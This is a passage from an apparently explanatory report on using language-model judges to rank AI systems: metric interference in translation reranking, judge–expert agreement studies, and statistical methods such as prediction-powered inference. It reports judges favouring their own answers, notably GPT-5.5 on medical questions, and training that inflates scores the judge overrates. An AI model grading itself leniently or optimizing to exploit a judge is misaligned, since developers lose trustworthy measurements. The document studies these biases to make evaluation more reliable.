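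In one experiment on Chinese–English translation, a system produced 20 candidates per sentence. One version of the system chose among them using COMET, a trained translation metric, and two others each used a model judge, Prometheus 2 or InstructScore. The researchers evaluated every version with all three scorers and with chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human one. Higher scores are better in every column.

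| Candidate chosen by | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no scorer | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 | 49.80 |
| COMET | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 | 48.87 |
| Prometheus 2 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 | 47.24 |

Each of the four scorers ranks a different system first. COMET and the two judges each rank their own version first, while chrF gives its highest score to the system that used no scorer. Without human ratings, these figures can't show which version is best.

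The effect was milder when a metric was used only to select the training data. For English–Chinese, three metrics each selected 80,000 training examples from a pool of ten million. Nearly all the evaluation metrics scored the resulting models above one trained on random examples, which was evidence that filtering worked. But each of the three metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so the metrics could not show which filter worked best.

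A related metric is often not independent enough to check a ranking, because developers train many translation metrics on similar data. In the 2024 WMT evaluation, a system that used COMET to choose its translations ranked first for all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well metrics ranked this system against the other strong systems. COMET scored 0.678, xCOMET 0.648 and MetricX 0.652, so switching from COMET to either of the others would have made the ranking slightly less accurate.

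Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses other metrics to predict what COMET would have scored without the interference. It raised accuracy on strong systems to 0.685 but barely changed accuracy over all the pairs that included the affected system (0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for COMET alone). Later variants using other metrics did better, reaching 0.866 on all pairs, but identifying the best choice of metrics required the human ratings.

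Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the organizers' automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and said that a human ranking would replace it. Professional annotators then evaluated the translations, as Kocmi (2025) describes in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

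### Keeping training and evaluation apart

The minimum precaution is to keep the judge that provides training feedback out of the evaluation. For example, *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training models with lists of grading criteria, compares several training judges in an appendix while keeping Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluation judge. A 32-billion-parameter training judge was competitive with one of 235 billion and with a commercial Claude Sonnet model. Because the evaluation judge stayed the same, any change in the scores had to come from the trained models. The comparison isn't completely neutral, since the Claude training judge belonged to the same family as the evaluation judge. It also rewarded longer answers, and more of the resulting model's answers ran into the length limit.

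The evaluation judge should come from a different developer than the training judge, and from a different model family than any model that wrote training answers. Even then, the two judges' biases may overlap, so adding a quite different type of measure helps. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reserved one metric for choosing translations and evaluated them with five others, including the simple text-matching metrics BLEU and chrF. It also collected human ratings for English–Japanese. Human ratings are harder to replace in open-ended chat, which has no reference translation to match against.

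Comparisons need particular care when methods optimize to different degrees. Suppose a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts picks the best of four answers for one method and the best of 1,024 for another. The second method has far more chances to select an answer that the judge overrates, so its lead may be inflated. Comparing the methods at several levels of optimization is safer than comparing only their highest scores.

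People should check the result after heavy optimization, even if two judges agree. The most useful comparison is between the trained model and the model it started from, because it shows whether training helped. At AlpacaFarm's prices, having people rate both against the reference system on all 805 instructions would cost $484. Checking one or two earlier versions from the same training run can also show whether people's preference peaked before the judge's did.

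## Tasks where the judge differs from the people who matter

AlpacaFarm's judges were much stronger than the models they judged, and they only had to match crowdworkers on short, simple requests. A developer comparing leading models on medical or legal work doesn't have a judge that much stronger than the models, and the judge has to match specialists on more complex requests.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared judges with people on harder tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) asked 678 working creatives to choose between marketing campaign ideas. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers to questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) collected expert grades for long answers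 about business decisions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had three senior law students score a model's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases. In *BenGER*, the German law benchmark, human graders marked some of the exam solutions.

| Task | Compared | People | Agreement among the people | Judge and people, single answers | Judge and people, ranking |
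| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing ideas | 16 systems | 678 creatives | top system beats bottom one in 61% of votes | – | rho 0.04 to 0.63 |
| Clinical questions | 4 systems | 149 physicians | 74% to 77% of choices | – | tau −0.20 to 0.47 |
| Business decisions | 6 systems | 47 experts, two per answer | tau 0.34 to 0.43 within a question | tau 0.47 to 0.51 within a question | same order |
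| Human-rights cases | 3 prompts for one model | 3 law students | alpha 0.09; 87% of scores within a point | rho 0.16 to 0.33 | same order |
| German law exams | 12 systems | 5 graders, three per answer | intraclass correlation 0.63 | *r* 0.64 on model-written answers | people did not rank the systems |

### Low agreement on rankings

Bhat and colleagues gave three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) the same 11,012 pairs that the creatives had seen. They tried three judging prompts on three kinds of task (short insights, campaign ideas and "wild ideas"), which produced 27 correlations with the human ranking. They describe the correlations as typically 0.35 or lower. The median is 0.33, and 16 of the 27 are in that range. With 16 systems to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 before it is clearly different from zero, and only five do. Bhat and colleagues conclude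 that model judges should not be used to rank models in this field.

The human ranking was also very uncertain. If the votes were divided evenly, each system took part in about 460 comparisons per kind of task. Sixteen equally good systems would then show a gap of about 0.3 between the best and worst Bradley–Terry scores (the logarithms of the strengths) by chance, and the actual gap was rarely larger than that. Across all tasks the gap was 0.45, well above the roughly 0.18 expected by chance, so the systems do differ somewhat. But for a single kind of task, a second panel of creatives might not have reproduced the first panel's ranking much better than the judges did.

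Noise is a less plausible explanation for the disagreement in the medical study. The study compared OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and also used the last three as judges. Physicians compared the systems on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five. The average tau with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the judges into a jury gave −0.07.

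These figures are consistent with averages over the five criteria, each with six pairs of systems. If they are averages, GPT-5.5 ordered 18 of the 30 pairs differently from the physicians, the jury 16, Claude 11 and Gemini 8. Feng and colleagues say that the judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system, but GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have put a different system first on at least one criterion. Their average taus are negative, and any ranking of four systems that puts the physicians' top system first has a tau of at least 0.

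One cause of the disagreement is self-preference, which was strong in GPT-5.5, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. A few of the reversed pairs may be harmless. For example, the physicians' accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were less than a point apart, so either order would have been reasonable.

A judge may rank systems less accurately than its agreement with experts on single answers would suggest. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which the correlation between judge and expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), licensed physicians and a judge used the same criteria to score clinical notes by three models, and the Spearman correlations on one set of 50 cases were between 0.63 and 0.87. Such correlations can be high because some notes are much better than others, regardless of which model wrote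 them, whereas ranking a few leading systems depends on smaller differences.

### Weak agreement on answers, but the same order

Raina and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 with no guidance on legal method, with a step-by-step method written by an expert, and with a method the model itself had derived from the European Court of Human Rights' official guide. Three students and three judges scored how fully each analysis covered the court's own reasoning in 22 cases. The expert's method averaged 4.45 from the students and 4.13 from the judges, the model's own method 4.22 and 4.00, and the unguided prompt 3.95 and 3.61. All six people ranked the expert's method first and the unguided prompt last.

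Three prompts can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order would match one time in six. The judges also resemble one another, so their shared order is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. The match is therefore only mild evidence that judges can replace the students here.

The weak correlations on single scores are mild evidence too, in the other direction. The students' own agreement beyond chance was very low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09). Raina and colleagues explain this by the fact that nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale, which left little variation to agree about. But that also lowers the judges' correlation with the students. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's score, the average of three students has a reliability of

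3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23

and even a judge that perfectly tracked what the students had in common would reach a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33, the best of the three judges, looks less poor beside that figure.

The business study had a much clearer human ranking. Its experts graded answers to 413 questions drawn from real cases, and every system differed significantly from the next in the ranking. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was not one of the systems compared. Like the experts, it scored each answer from 1 to 5 on general criteria and against a checklist written for that question.

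| System | General score, experts | General score, judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

All four columns rank the six systems in the same order, which a random ranking would match with a probability of 1 in 720. Arnal and colleagues still conclude that the judge fails, because it overrates the best systems and underrates the worst. They say the wider spread of its scores also explains why the judge agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

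That explanation is doubtful. The agreement figures are Kendall's taus, which depend only on order, so stretching the scores can't raise them. More likely, the judge applies its standards more consistently than one expert does. The objection to its scores is sound when they are used to measure how often a system does acceptable work. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets at least 60% of the checklist, and the judge's checklist scores are up to 11 points lower than the experts'. A developer who needs the share of tasks solved can't rely on this judge for it, even though its ranking was right.

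### Agreement between judges

In the German law benchmark, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order as five other judges did (rho 0.92 to 0.97). This doesn't show that it agrees with people, who never ranked the systems. They graded only 45 solutions, 15 of them from models, which is too few to compare 12 systems.

On those 15 model-written solutions, the main judge's scores correlated with the graders' average at 0.64, compared with 0.76 on the 30 that people had written, some with AI help. *BenGER* also used a stricter test, which the judge passes for a given grader if it is at least as close to the other graders as that grader is. The judge passed for three of the five graders on human-written solutions and for none on model-written ones. Each grader had marked only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, so a good judge could easily have failed.

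Some judges also inflated scores much more for model-written solutions than for human-written ones. On a 100-point scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 7 points higher than the graders did and model-written ones 18 points higher. Even if this bias didn't change the models' ranking, it would make them look too good compared with human lawyers. The main judge had almost no such bias.

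Comparing judges with one another is still a cheap way to discard bad ones. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this to choose judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. One judge flagged hallucinations that none of the other four found. The researchers have not yet done the final step, which is grading by experts.

### Languages the judge knows less well

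Some tasks are hard for a judge because of the language. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), judges and native speakers scored model-written text in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. On single answers, rho was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence, and only 0.16 for the quality of the language itself, a value not clearly different from zero. On that last criterion, the judges ranked GPT-2 base above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers ranked them the other way round. The judges were trained mostly on Russian and English, and the researchers suggest that they notice formal errors but not whether Bashkir sounds natural. These judges also made the gaps between systems smaller, whereas the business judge had made them larger, so a developer can't assume that every judge exaggerates differences.

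The choice of judge can matter even more in low-resource languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested judges on translations with human scores. With the same prompting strategy, Gemma's rho on single answers was 0.46 and Aya's was 0.22. Those translations were the only non-English material with human scores, so the paper's results for summaries, questions and mathematics in low-resource languages were not checked against human scores.

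Judges may agree with people more closely when ranking systems than when scoring single answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which some judges of about 100 billion parameters ranked systems almost as people did on one task, though they agreed with people only moderately on single answers. Other judges ranked the same systems poorly.

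### Grading answers the judge could not write

Recognizing a good answer can be easier than writing one, so a judge need not be stronger than every system it grades. But a judge that can't solve a problem may pick the answer that sounds more confident. The studies in this section show how such judges have done in practice, and the next section covers a theorem on the limit to how many human labels they can save.

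GPT-5.4-mini's own scores placed it sixth of the 12 systems in the German law benchmark, about ten points behind the leaders. Its ranking still had a rho of 0.97 with the ranking by Opus 4.7, one of those leaders. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked two systems in the same order as the experts in the business study, although it had scored 10 to 13 points below earlier versions of those systems, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on the law exams.

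GPT-5.4-mini graded with an expert's solution to each law case, and DeepSeek graded with the experts' checklists. The medical judges, which were about as strong as most of the systems they graded, had no such aids and did much worse. This suggests that the aids matter but doesn't prove it, because the medical judges were also grading themselves and had fewer systems to rank.

In the law results, GPT-5.4-mini ranked itself sixth, one place above DeepSeek V4 Pro, while all five other judges ranked it below DeepSeek, in seventh or eighth place. The gap was only 2.5 points over 15 tasks, so it may be chance, or the judge may have failed to detect errors in its own answers even when given the correct solution.

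### What reference answers and rubrics repair

The clearest test of judging with and without a reference answer comes from the 2023 MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 compared answers to ten maths questions in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 verdicts. With a reference answer, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 wrote the references itself, before seeing the answers it was to judge. This method can therefore stop a judge from being misled about problems it can solve, but someone else has to write the reference for harder problems.

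A rubric, or list of grading criteria, can also make people's scores more consistent with each other. In the business study, the correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was 0.29 on the general criteria and 0.52 on the question's own checklist. The judge's agreement with individual experts rose much less, from a tau of 0.48 to 0.51. Much of a checklist's value may therefore come from making the human scores used as the reference more consistent.

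Judges tend to agree with people most on things that can be checked. One study of legal summaries, covered in the multilingual review, found correlations of 0.27 to 0.30 for concrete matters, such as the articles cited, and 0.07 for clarity and coherence. The law benchmark showed a similar pattern, with the lowest agreement on presentation and form. Chlapanis and colleagues, cited by Raina and colleagues, found that judges matched experts on Greek bar exams only when the judges had detailed rubrics tied to passages in expert answers.

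Reference answers and rubrics have costs, however:

- A reference can make the judge mark down a valid answer that takes another route. *BenGER* reports that disagreement with graders was concentrated partly on such answers. The opposite worry, that the judge would reward copying, was not borne out there. It gave solutions whose wording was close to the reference lower marks than the graders did.
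- A rubric fixes in advance what counts as a good answer. Feng and colleagues chose direct comparisons for this reason, citing evidence that rubrics are less accurate in fields that need a lot of expertise.
- Some judges still grade badly with the right answer in the prompt, as two of the three did in Zhang and colleagues' study of Chinese exam questions.

Simple text matching is also not good enough, even with a reference answer. On 32 business questions with expert-written answers, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 had identical ROUGE and BLEU overlap scores, although the experts gave them clearly different average ratings of 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30.

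### Whose ranking the judge should match

Even professionals differ in how they rank models. In the marketing study, creatives in Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3. The judges also often put o3 near the top, so they would seem better at judging to an American agency than to a British one. However, the votes are so close that some of the difference between countries may be noise.

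Experts sometimes rank systems similarly even when their grading standards differ. Arnal and colleagues looked separately at the ten strictest and the ten most lenient graders, and both groups ranked the systems much as the whole panel did, except that the strict group did not clearly distinguish Fable 5 from GPT-5.5.

How researchers find their experts also matters. OpenEvidence supplied most of the medical questions and emailed the surveys, and 52% of the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an account and on questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its margin of wins over losses on accuracy was 14 points instead of 25. It still came out ahead in both checks, so its first place does not seem to depend on its own users. A judge that gave it a narrower lead than the physicians did overall might have been closer to the opinion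 of other doctors.

When a judge and people disagree, either may be wrong. The judge seems wrong when native speakers reject its judgments about their own language, or when GPT-5.5 rates its own medical answers highly and physicians rank them last. But people also reward presentation, which may be why the larger Claude judges in Han and Kim's study disagreed with casual voters.

Specialists also tended to prefer longer answers. On accuracy, all four medical systems won more often than they lost when their answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Length may therefore explain part of GPT-5.5's last place, in which case its high rating of its own answers was partly justified. The longer answers may equally have contained details that a doctor needs. The preference votes can't show which explanation is right, but a specialist could check the facts in a sample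 of the disputed answers without choosing a favourite.

Which people the judge should agree with depends on what the ranking is for. A company that wants users to enjoy a general chatbot should prefer a judge that matches casual voters, including their taste for a friendly layout. If the system will advise doctors or lawyers, agreement with casual voters is weak evidence that the judge ranks well, because those voters may not notice the errors that matter most.

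## Checking and correcting the ranking with a small human sample

Once a developer has decided whose preferences the ranking should follow, those people can check the judge by comparing a few hundred of the same answers themselves. These trusted verdicts, which statisticians call labels, can confirm the judge's order, correct it or show that the judge is useless. But adding judge verdicts to the labels usually reduces the number of labels needed by less than half. Larger reductions come from trusting the judge on systems that people never checked.

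### Five steps

1. Write down the decision that depends on the ranking, and the lead that would settle it, such as "switch to method B if people prefer it by ten points". This takes no labels, but it determines how many the other steps take.
2. Draw instructions at random and ask people to compare every system's answer with the reference system's, without showing them the judge's verdicts. A first look at 100 instructions puts the judge's rate of disagreement with people within about nine points. For six systems, that takes 600 labels.
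3. For each system, subtract the judge's win rate on the labelled instructions from the human win rate. The result is that system's correction. With 100 labels, its standard error is about 4.5 points if judge and people disagree on 20% of verdicts, and 5.9 points if they disagree on 35%.
4. Test whether the corrections differ between systems. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference takes about 310 labels per system at 20% disagreement and 550 at 35%.
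5. Accept the judge's order where no plausible difference between corrections could close the gap it found. Correct the win rates where one could. Abandon the judge if the labels are about as precise without it. This step needs no new labels.

The sample of instructions sent to people has to be random. The judge probably errs more often on instructions where two judges disagree, and perhaps more for one system than for another, so sending only those could bias the correction.

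Each system needs its own correction because a judge that often agrees with people can still be heavily biased. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate that, in the worst case, a judge that agrees with people on 80% of verdicts could overrate one system by 20 points and underrate another by 20. Agreement alone would therefore guarantee the correct order only for systems more than 40 points apart.

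Corrections can also differ between systems when the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. If both error rates are 35%, systems with human win rates of 60% and 40% get judged win rates of 53% and 47%. The corrections are then +7 and −7 points, although the order is right. To recognize this case, the developer can estimate the two error rates, *e*₀ and *e*₁, for each system and compare them across systems. This check takes more labels, because each rate is estimated from only about half of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in one error rate, the developer needs about 500 labels per system if the rates are near 20%, and about 710 if they are near 35%. A developer who only needs the order can skip this check and look at the corrected gap.

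Finding no significant difference means little in a small sample. With 100 labels per system and 35% disagreement, the margin of error on the difference between two corrections is 16 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. After the first look, the developer should set the final number of labels using only the disagreement rate, because collecting labels until a difference becomes significant makes false positives much more likely.

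### Prediction-powered inference

The standard way to combine many judge verdicts with a few labels is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For *N* instructions in total, of which people labelled *n*, the corrected win rate is

*ŵ* = (1/*N*) Σ *j*ᵢ over all instructions + (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ − *j*ᵢ) over the labelled instructions

Here *j*ᵢ is 1 if the judge picks the system on instruction *i* and 0 if it picks the reference, and *h*ᵢ is defined the same way for people's choices. The first term is the judge's win rate, and the second is the correction from step 3. The judge's bias appears in both terms with opposite signs, so it cancels on average, whatever its size. Dorner and colleagues take the first average over only the unlabelled instructions, which makes little difference when few instructions are labelled.

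In this invented example, the judge compared systems P and Q with the reference on 2,000 instructions, and people labelled 400 of them for each system.

| | System P | System Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's win rate on all 2,000 instructions | 57% | 52% |
| Judge picked the system, people the reference | 60 | 34 |
| People picked the system, judge the reference | 20 | 46 |
| Correction | (20 − 60)/400 = −10 points | (46 − 34)/400 = +3 points |
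| Corrected win rate | 47% | 55% |

The judge put P five points ahead (standard error 1.6), so its result looked conclusive. It also agreed with people on 320 of 400 instructions for each system, but most of its mistakes on P were in P's favour. The corrections for the two systems differ by 13 points (standard error 3.1), and applying them puts Q eight points ahead, with a 95% interval of about two to fourteen points.

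The human labels alone would have shown the same reversal. If the judge's win rates on the labelled instructions were also 57% and 52%, people preferred P on 47% of them and Q on 55%. Using the judge as well only reduces the standard error of the gap slightly, from 3.5 points to 3.2.

A worse judge would have made the estimate less precise. When the judge disagrees with people on more than a quarter of the verdicts, the difference *h* − *j* varies more than *h* does, so the correction alone is noisier than a plain human win rate. The remedy is to give the judge a weight λ:

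*ŵ* = human win rate on the labelled instructions + λ × (judge's win rate on all instructions − judge's win rate on the labelled ones)

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 the judge's verdicts drop out. The best λ is the covariance of human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. It is about 0.6 for both P and Q and lowers the standard error of the gap to 3.0 points. The 400 human labels per system then give about the same precision as 570 would without the judge.

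The next table shows how many labels per system give an 80% chance of confirming a lead at the 95% level. It assumes win rates near 50%, equally frequent errors in both directions, and enough judge verdicts to make their own noise negligible.

| Lead to confirm | People alone | Judge disagrees on 20%, λ = 1 | Judge disagrees on 20%, best λ | Judge disagrees on 35%, λ = 1 | Judge disagrees on 35%, best λ |
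| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 100 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 90 |
| 10 points | 390 | 310 | 250 | 550 | 360 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1,260 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 1,430 |

The number of human labels needed to confirm a lead depends far more on the size of the lead than on the judge. Confirming a 20-point lead takes about a hundred labels per system with or without a judge, while AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions are too few to confirm a five-point lead reliably, even with the better judge.

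Correcting for a known bias without labels is riskier. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length made it harder to find the best candidates among SummEval's news summaries, because people tended to score longer ones higher. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing why the judge and people differ. It also works for scores with three or more levels, where Vossler and colleagues proved that error can reverse the order even when it is perfectly uniform.

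### Why the saving rarely exceeds half

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels an unbiased method needs by at most half, however many verdicts the developer adds. This limit matters most to developers of leading models, who have no stronger model to use as a judge.

The theorem covers any score of 0 or 1, such as right or wrong, safe or unsafe, win or loss. "No more accurate" means that the judge agrees with people on at least half of the verdicts, but no more often than the system scores 1. On questions with two possible answers, the judge's agreement rate is its own accuracy on the questions, so the definition compares the judge's accuracy with the system's.

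An example with a strong system shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the system answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right about 90% of the answers. A judge that marked every answer as correct would reach that accuracy and contribute nothing. The most informative judge with that accuracy flags 20% of the answers as wrong, half of them rightly, and misses no wrong answer. With unlimited verdicts, we know exactly how often the judge flags an answer, but we need people to find out what share of the flagged answers are wrong. Without the judge, the variance of a human score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the judge's verdict is known, only the flagged answers are uncertain, and the average variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 human labels alone. If the system's success rate and the judge's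 accuracy are both *b*, the same calculation gives 2*b*, which approaches two as the system approaches perfection.

In general, a label is worth at most 1/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The theorem follows because *r*² is at most one half under its condition, so the limit is at most 2.

In comparisons with a reference system, that condition often fails, because the success rate is then a win rate. AlpacaFarm's pool agreed with people on 65% of verdicts, while its six trained models won only 38% to 55% of their comparisons. The general limit still applies, though, and it is strict enough. For a win rate near 50% and equally frequent errors in both directions, *r* is twice the agreement rate minus one:

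| Judge agrees with people on | *r*² | Worth of one label | Labels saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.09 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.56 | 36% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.78 | 64% |

A judge would have to match individual human verdicts more than 85% of the time to save over half of the labels. People often agree with one another less than that, so the obstacle is partly human inconsistency, which better judge models can't remove.

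The measured savings in labels fit these limits. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, one label was worth nearly two labels without a judge for some of the six systems, but never a full two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a label was worth more than two only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

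The theorem rests on three further assumptions, and a developer may be able to escape some of them:

- The judge gives a bare verdict. If it instead reports how probable each answer is, the labels go somewhat further. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, this took the worth of a label slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, a model about five points less accurate than the judge. For the stronger Claude 3.5 it stayed below two.
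- People label a uniform random sample. Other ways of sampling could do better, but splitting the questions into groups and sampling from each rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling without a judge.
- The estimator is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box. Someone who knows more about the judge's errors can use that knowledge, at the risk of being wrong about them.

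The limit also weakens steadily as the judge becomes more accurate than the system. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, one human label could be worth up to four labels used without the judge. A judge is therefore more useful for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

Without any labels, a judge weaker than the systems it ranks can be worse than useless. Dorner and colleagues consider two-choice questions marked against the judge's own answers. If every system gets right all the questions that the judge does, and some others too, the judge ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order, because a system is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

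### Using what is already known about the judge

With only a few dozen labels, an estimate of the judge's error can be implausible by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits the estimate to a plausible range. The method jointly estimates how often the system fails, how often the judge catches a failure, and how often it raises a false alarm. It chooses the values that make all the human and judge verdicts most probable, but considers only judge error rates within a 75% interval from the labelled data. For example, if the judge raised a false alarm on 15 of 50 answers that people accepted, the method would consider only false-alarm rates between roughly 24% and 38%.

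The interval excludes the true rate about a quarter of the time, which introduces some bias, but the estimate varies less from sample to sample. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. If error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels.

A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each group. At best, its mean squared error was about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative, roughly the reduction that 43% more labels would give. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. Shen and colleagues estimated the failure rate of one system at a time. In a ranking, the added bias could differ between systems, so a better estimate for each system doesn't guarantee a better order.

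A developer with older human votes can go further and rank a new system without any labels for it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, learn each judge's habits from systems that both people and the judge have compared. Their model extends Bradley–Terry:

log-odds that the judge prefers *i* to *j* = *c* × (θᵢ − θⱼ) + *h*(*x*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ⱼ)

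The θs are the systems' strengths according to people, on a logarithmic scale. *c* is the judge's sensitivity to differences in strength, and *h* is its bias toward measured features *x* of an answer, such as length and formatting. Once *c* and *h* are known from the older systems, the judge's verdicts on a new system are enough to estimate its strength on the human scale.

In a simulation with 8,000 older comparisons, about 30% of them by people, placing the new system with 500 judge verdicts gave a typical error of 0.095 on this scale, while using 150 human comparisons instead gave 0.177. Error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so matching the judges' precision would have taken about 520 human comparisons.

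This saving is far larger than a factor of two because the method assumes that the judge treats the new system as it treated the old ones, which the theorem does not assume. The simulated data satisfied that assumption by construction. Real judges may not, particularly if the new system comes from the judge's own family and the measured features don't capture the resemblance. The method also outperformed its competitors on real Chatbot Arena data, which is better evidence, but a developer whose new system is unusual should still collect some labels for it.

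More judge verdicts can't replace the older human votes either. If the systems' strengths, as people judge them, were all twice as far apart and every judge were half as sensitive, the judges' verdicts would look the same, so only human votes can set the scale. Zhou and colleagues show that more verdicts therefore reduce the uncertainty about a new system's strength only down to a level that depends on the number of human votes. But more verdicts keep improving the comparison between two equally strong systems, because whether they are equal doesn't depend on the scale.

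### Choosing which comparisons people make

Human labels help more on close pairs than on pairs whose order is obvious. Even large human leaderboards leave many close pairs unresolved. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the votes on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the system in first place.

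If a platform shows people some pairs more often than others, it has to adjust for that when fitting Bradley–Terry strengths. These strengths only approximate real preferences, and the pairs with the most votes would otherwise dominate the fit, so the ranking could depend on which pairs the platform chose, even with unlimited votes. Sargent and colleagues therefore divide each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. A vote on a pair that the platform chooses 2% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on one it chooses 20% of the time.

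These large weights also magnify the noise in the rare votes. The judge helps here because the method predicts each vote from the judge's verdict and magnifies only the prediction error. Each pair of systems has its own λ, so the method can rely on the judge for some pairs and ignore it for others.

In synthetic experiments, this reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. Most of the reduction comes from being able to choose cheaper comparisons, for example by running an expensive model less often, so the 53% is not a measure of how many human votes were saved. In tests with real prompts and answers, the method also gave narrower intervals than human votes alone.

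The platform has to keep asking people about every pair at least some of the time. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of choosing a pair falls towards zero, the error in any well-behaved estimate of its win rate can't shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of votes. The only exception would be a judge that predicted every individual vote, which is impossible while people disagree with one another.

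### The saving in money

A noisy judge saves less money than its price per verdict suggests. If it errs 35% of the time, whichever answer is better, it narrows every gap to 30% of its true size, so each verdict carries about 0.30² = 9% of the information in a human one. AlpacaFarm's judge verdicts were 25 times cheaper than crowdwork, but at that error rate, ignoring bias, the same amount of information would be only 25 × 0.09 = 2.25 times cheaper.

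The discount is unnecessary for some judges. Four of the five judges that Han and Kim tested typically needed no more verdicts than people needed votes, although the comparison was coarse, using only samples of 25, 50 and 100. AlpacaFarm's judges didn't narrow the gaps between systems either. With such a judge, the saving is the full ratio of the price of a human vote to the price of a judge's verdict.

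Three of the five judges, however, left many pairs unsettled at every sample size, so using them would not save money at any price. More verdicts can even do harm. In simulations for *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, a model that treated all judges as equally reliable gave intervals that missed the true scores more often as the number of verdicts grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

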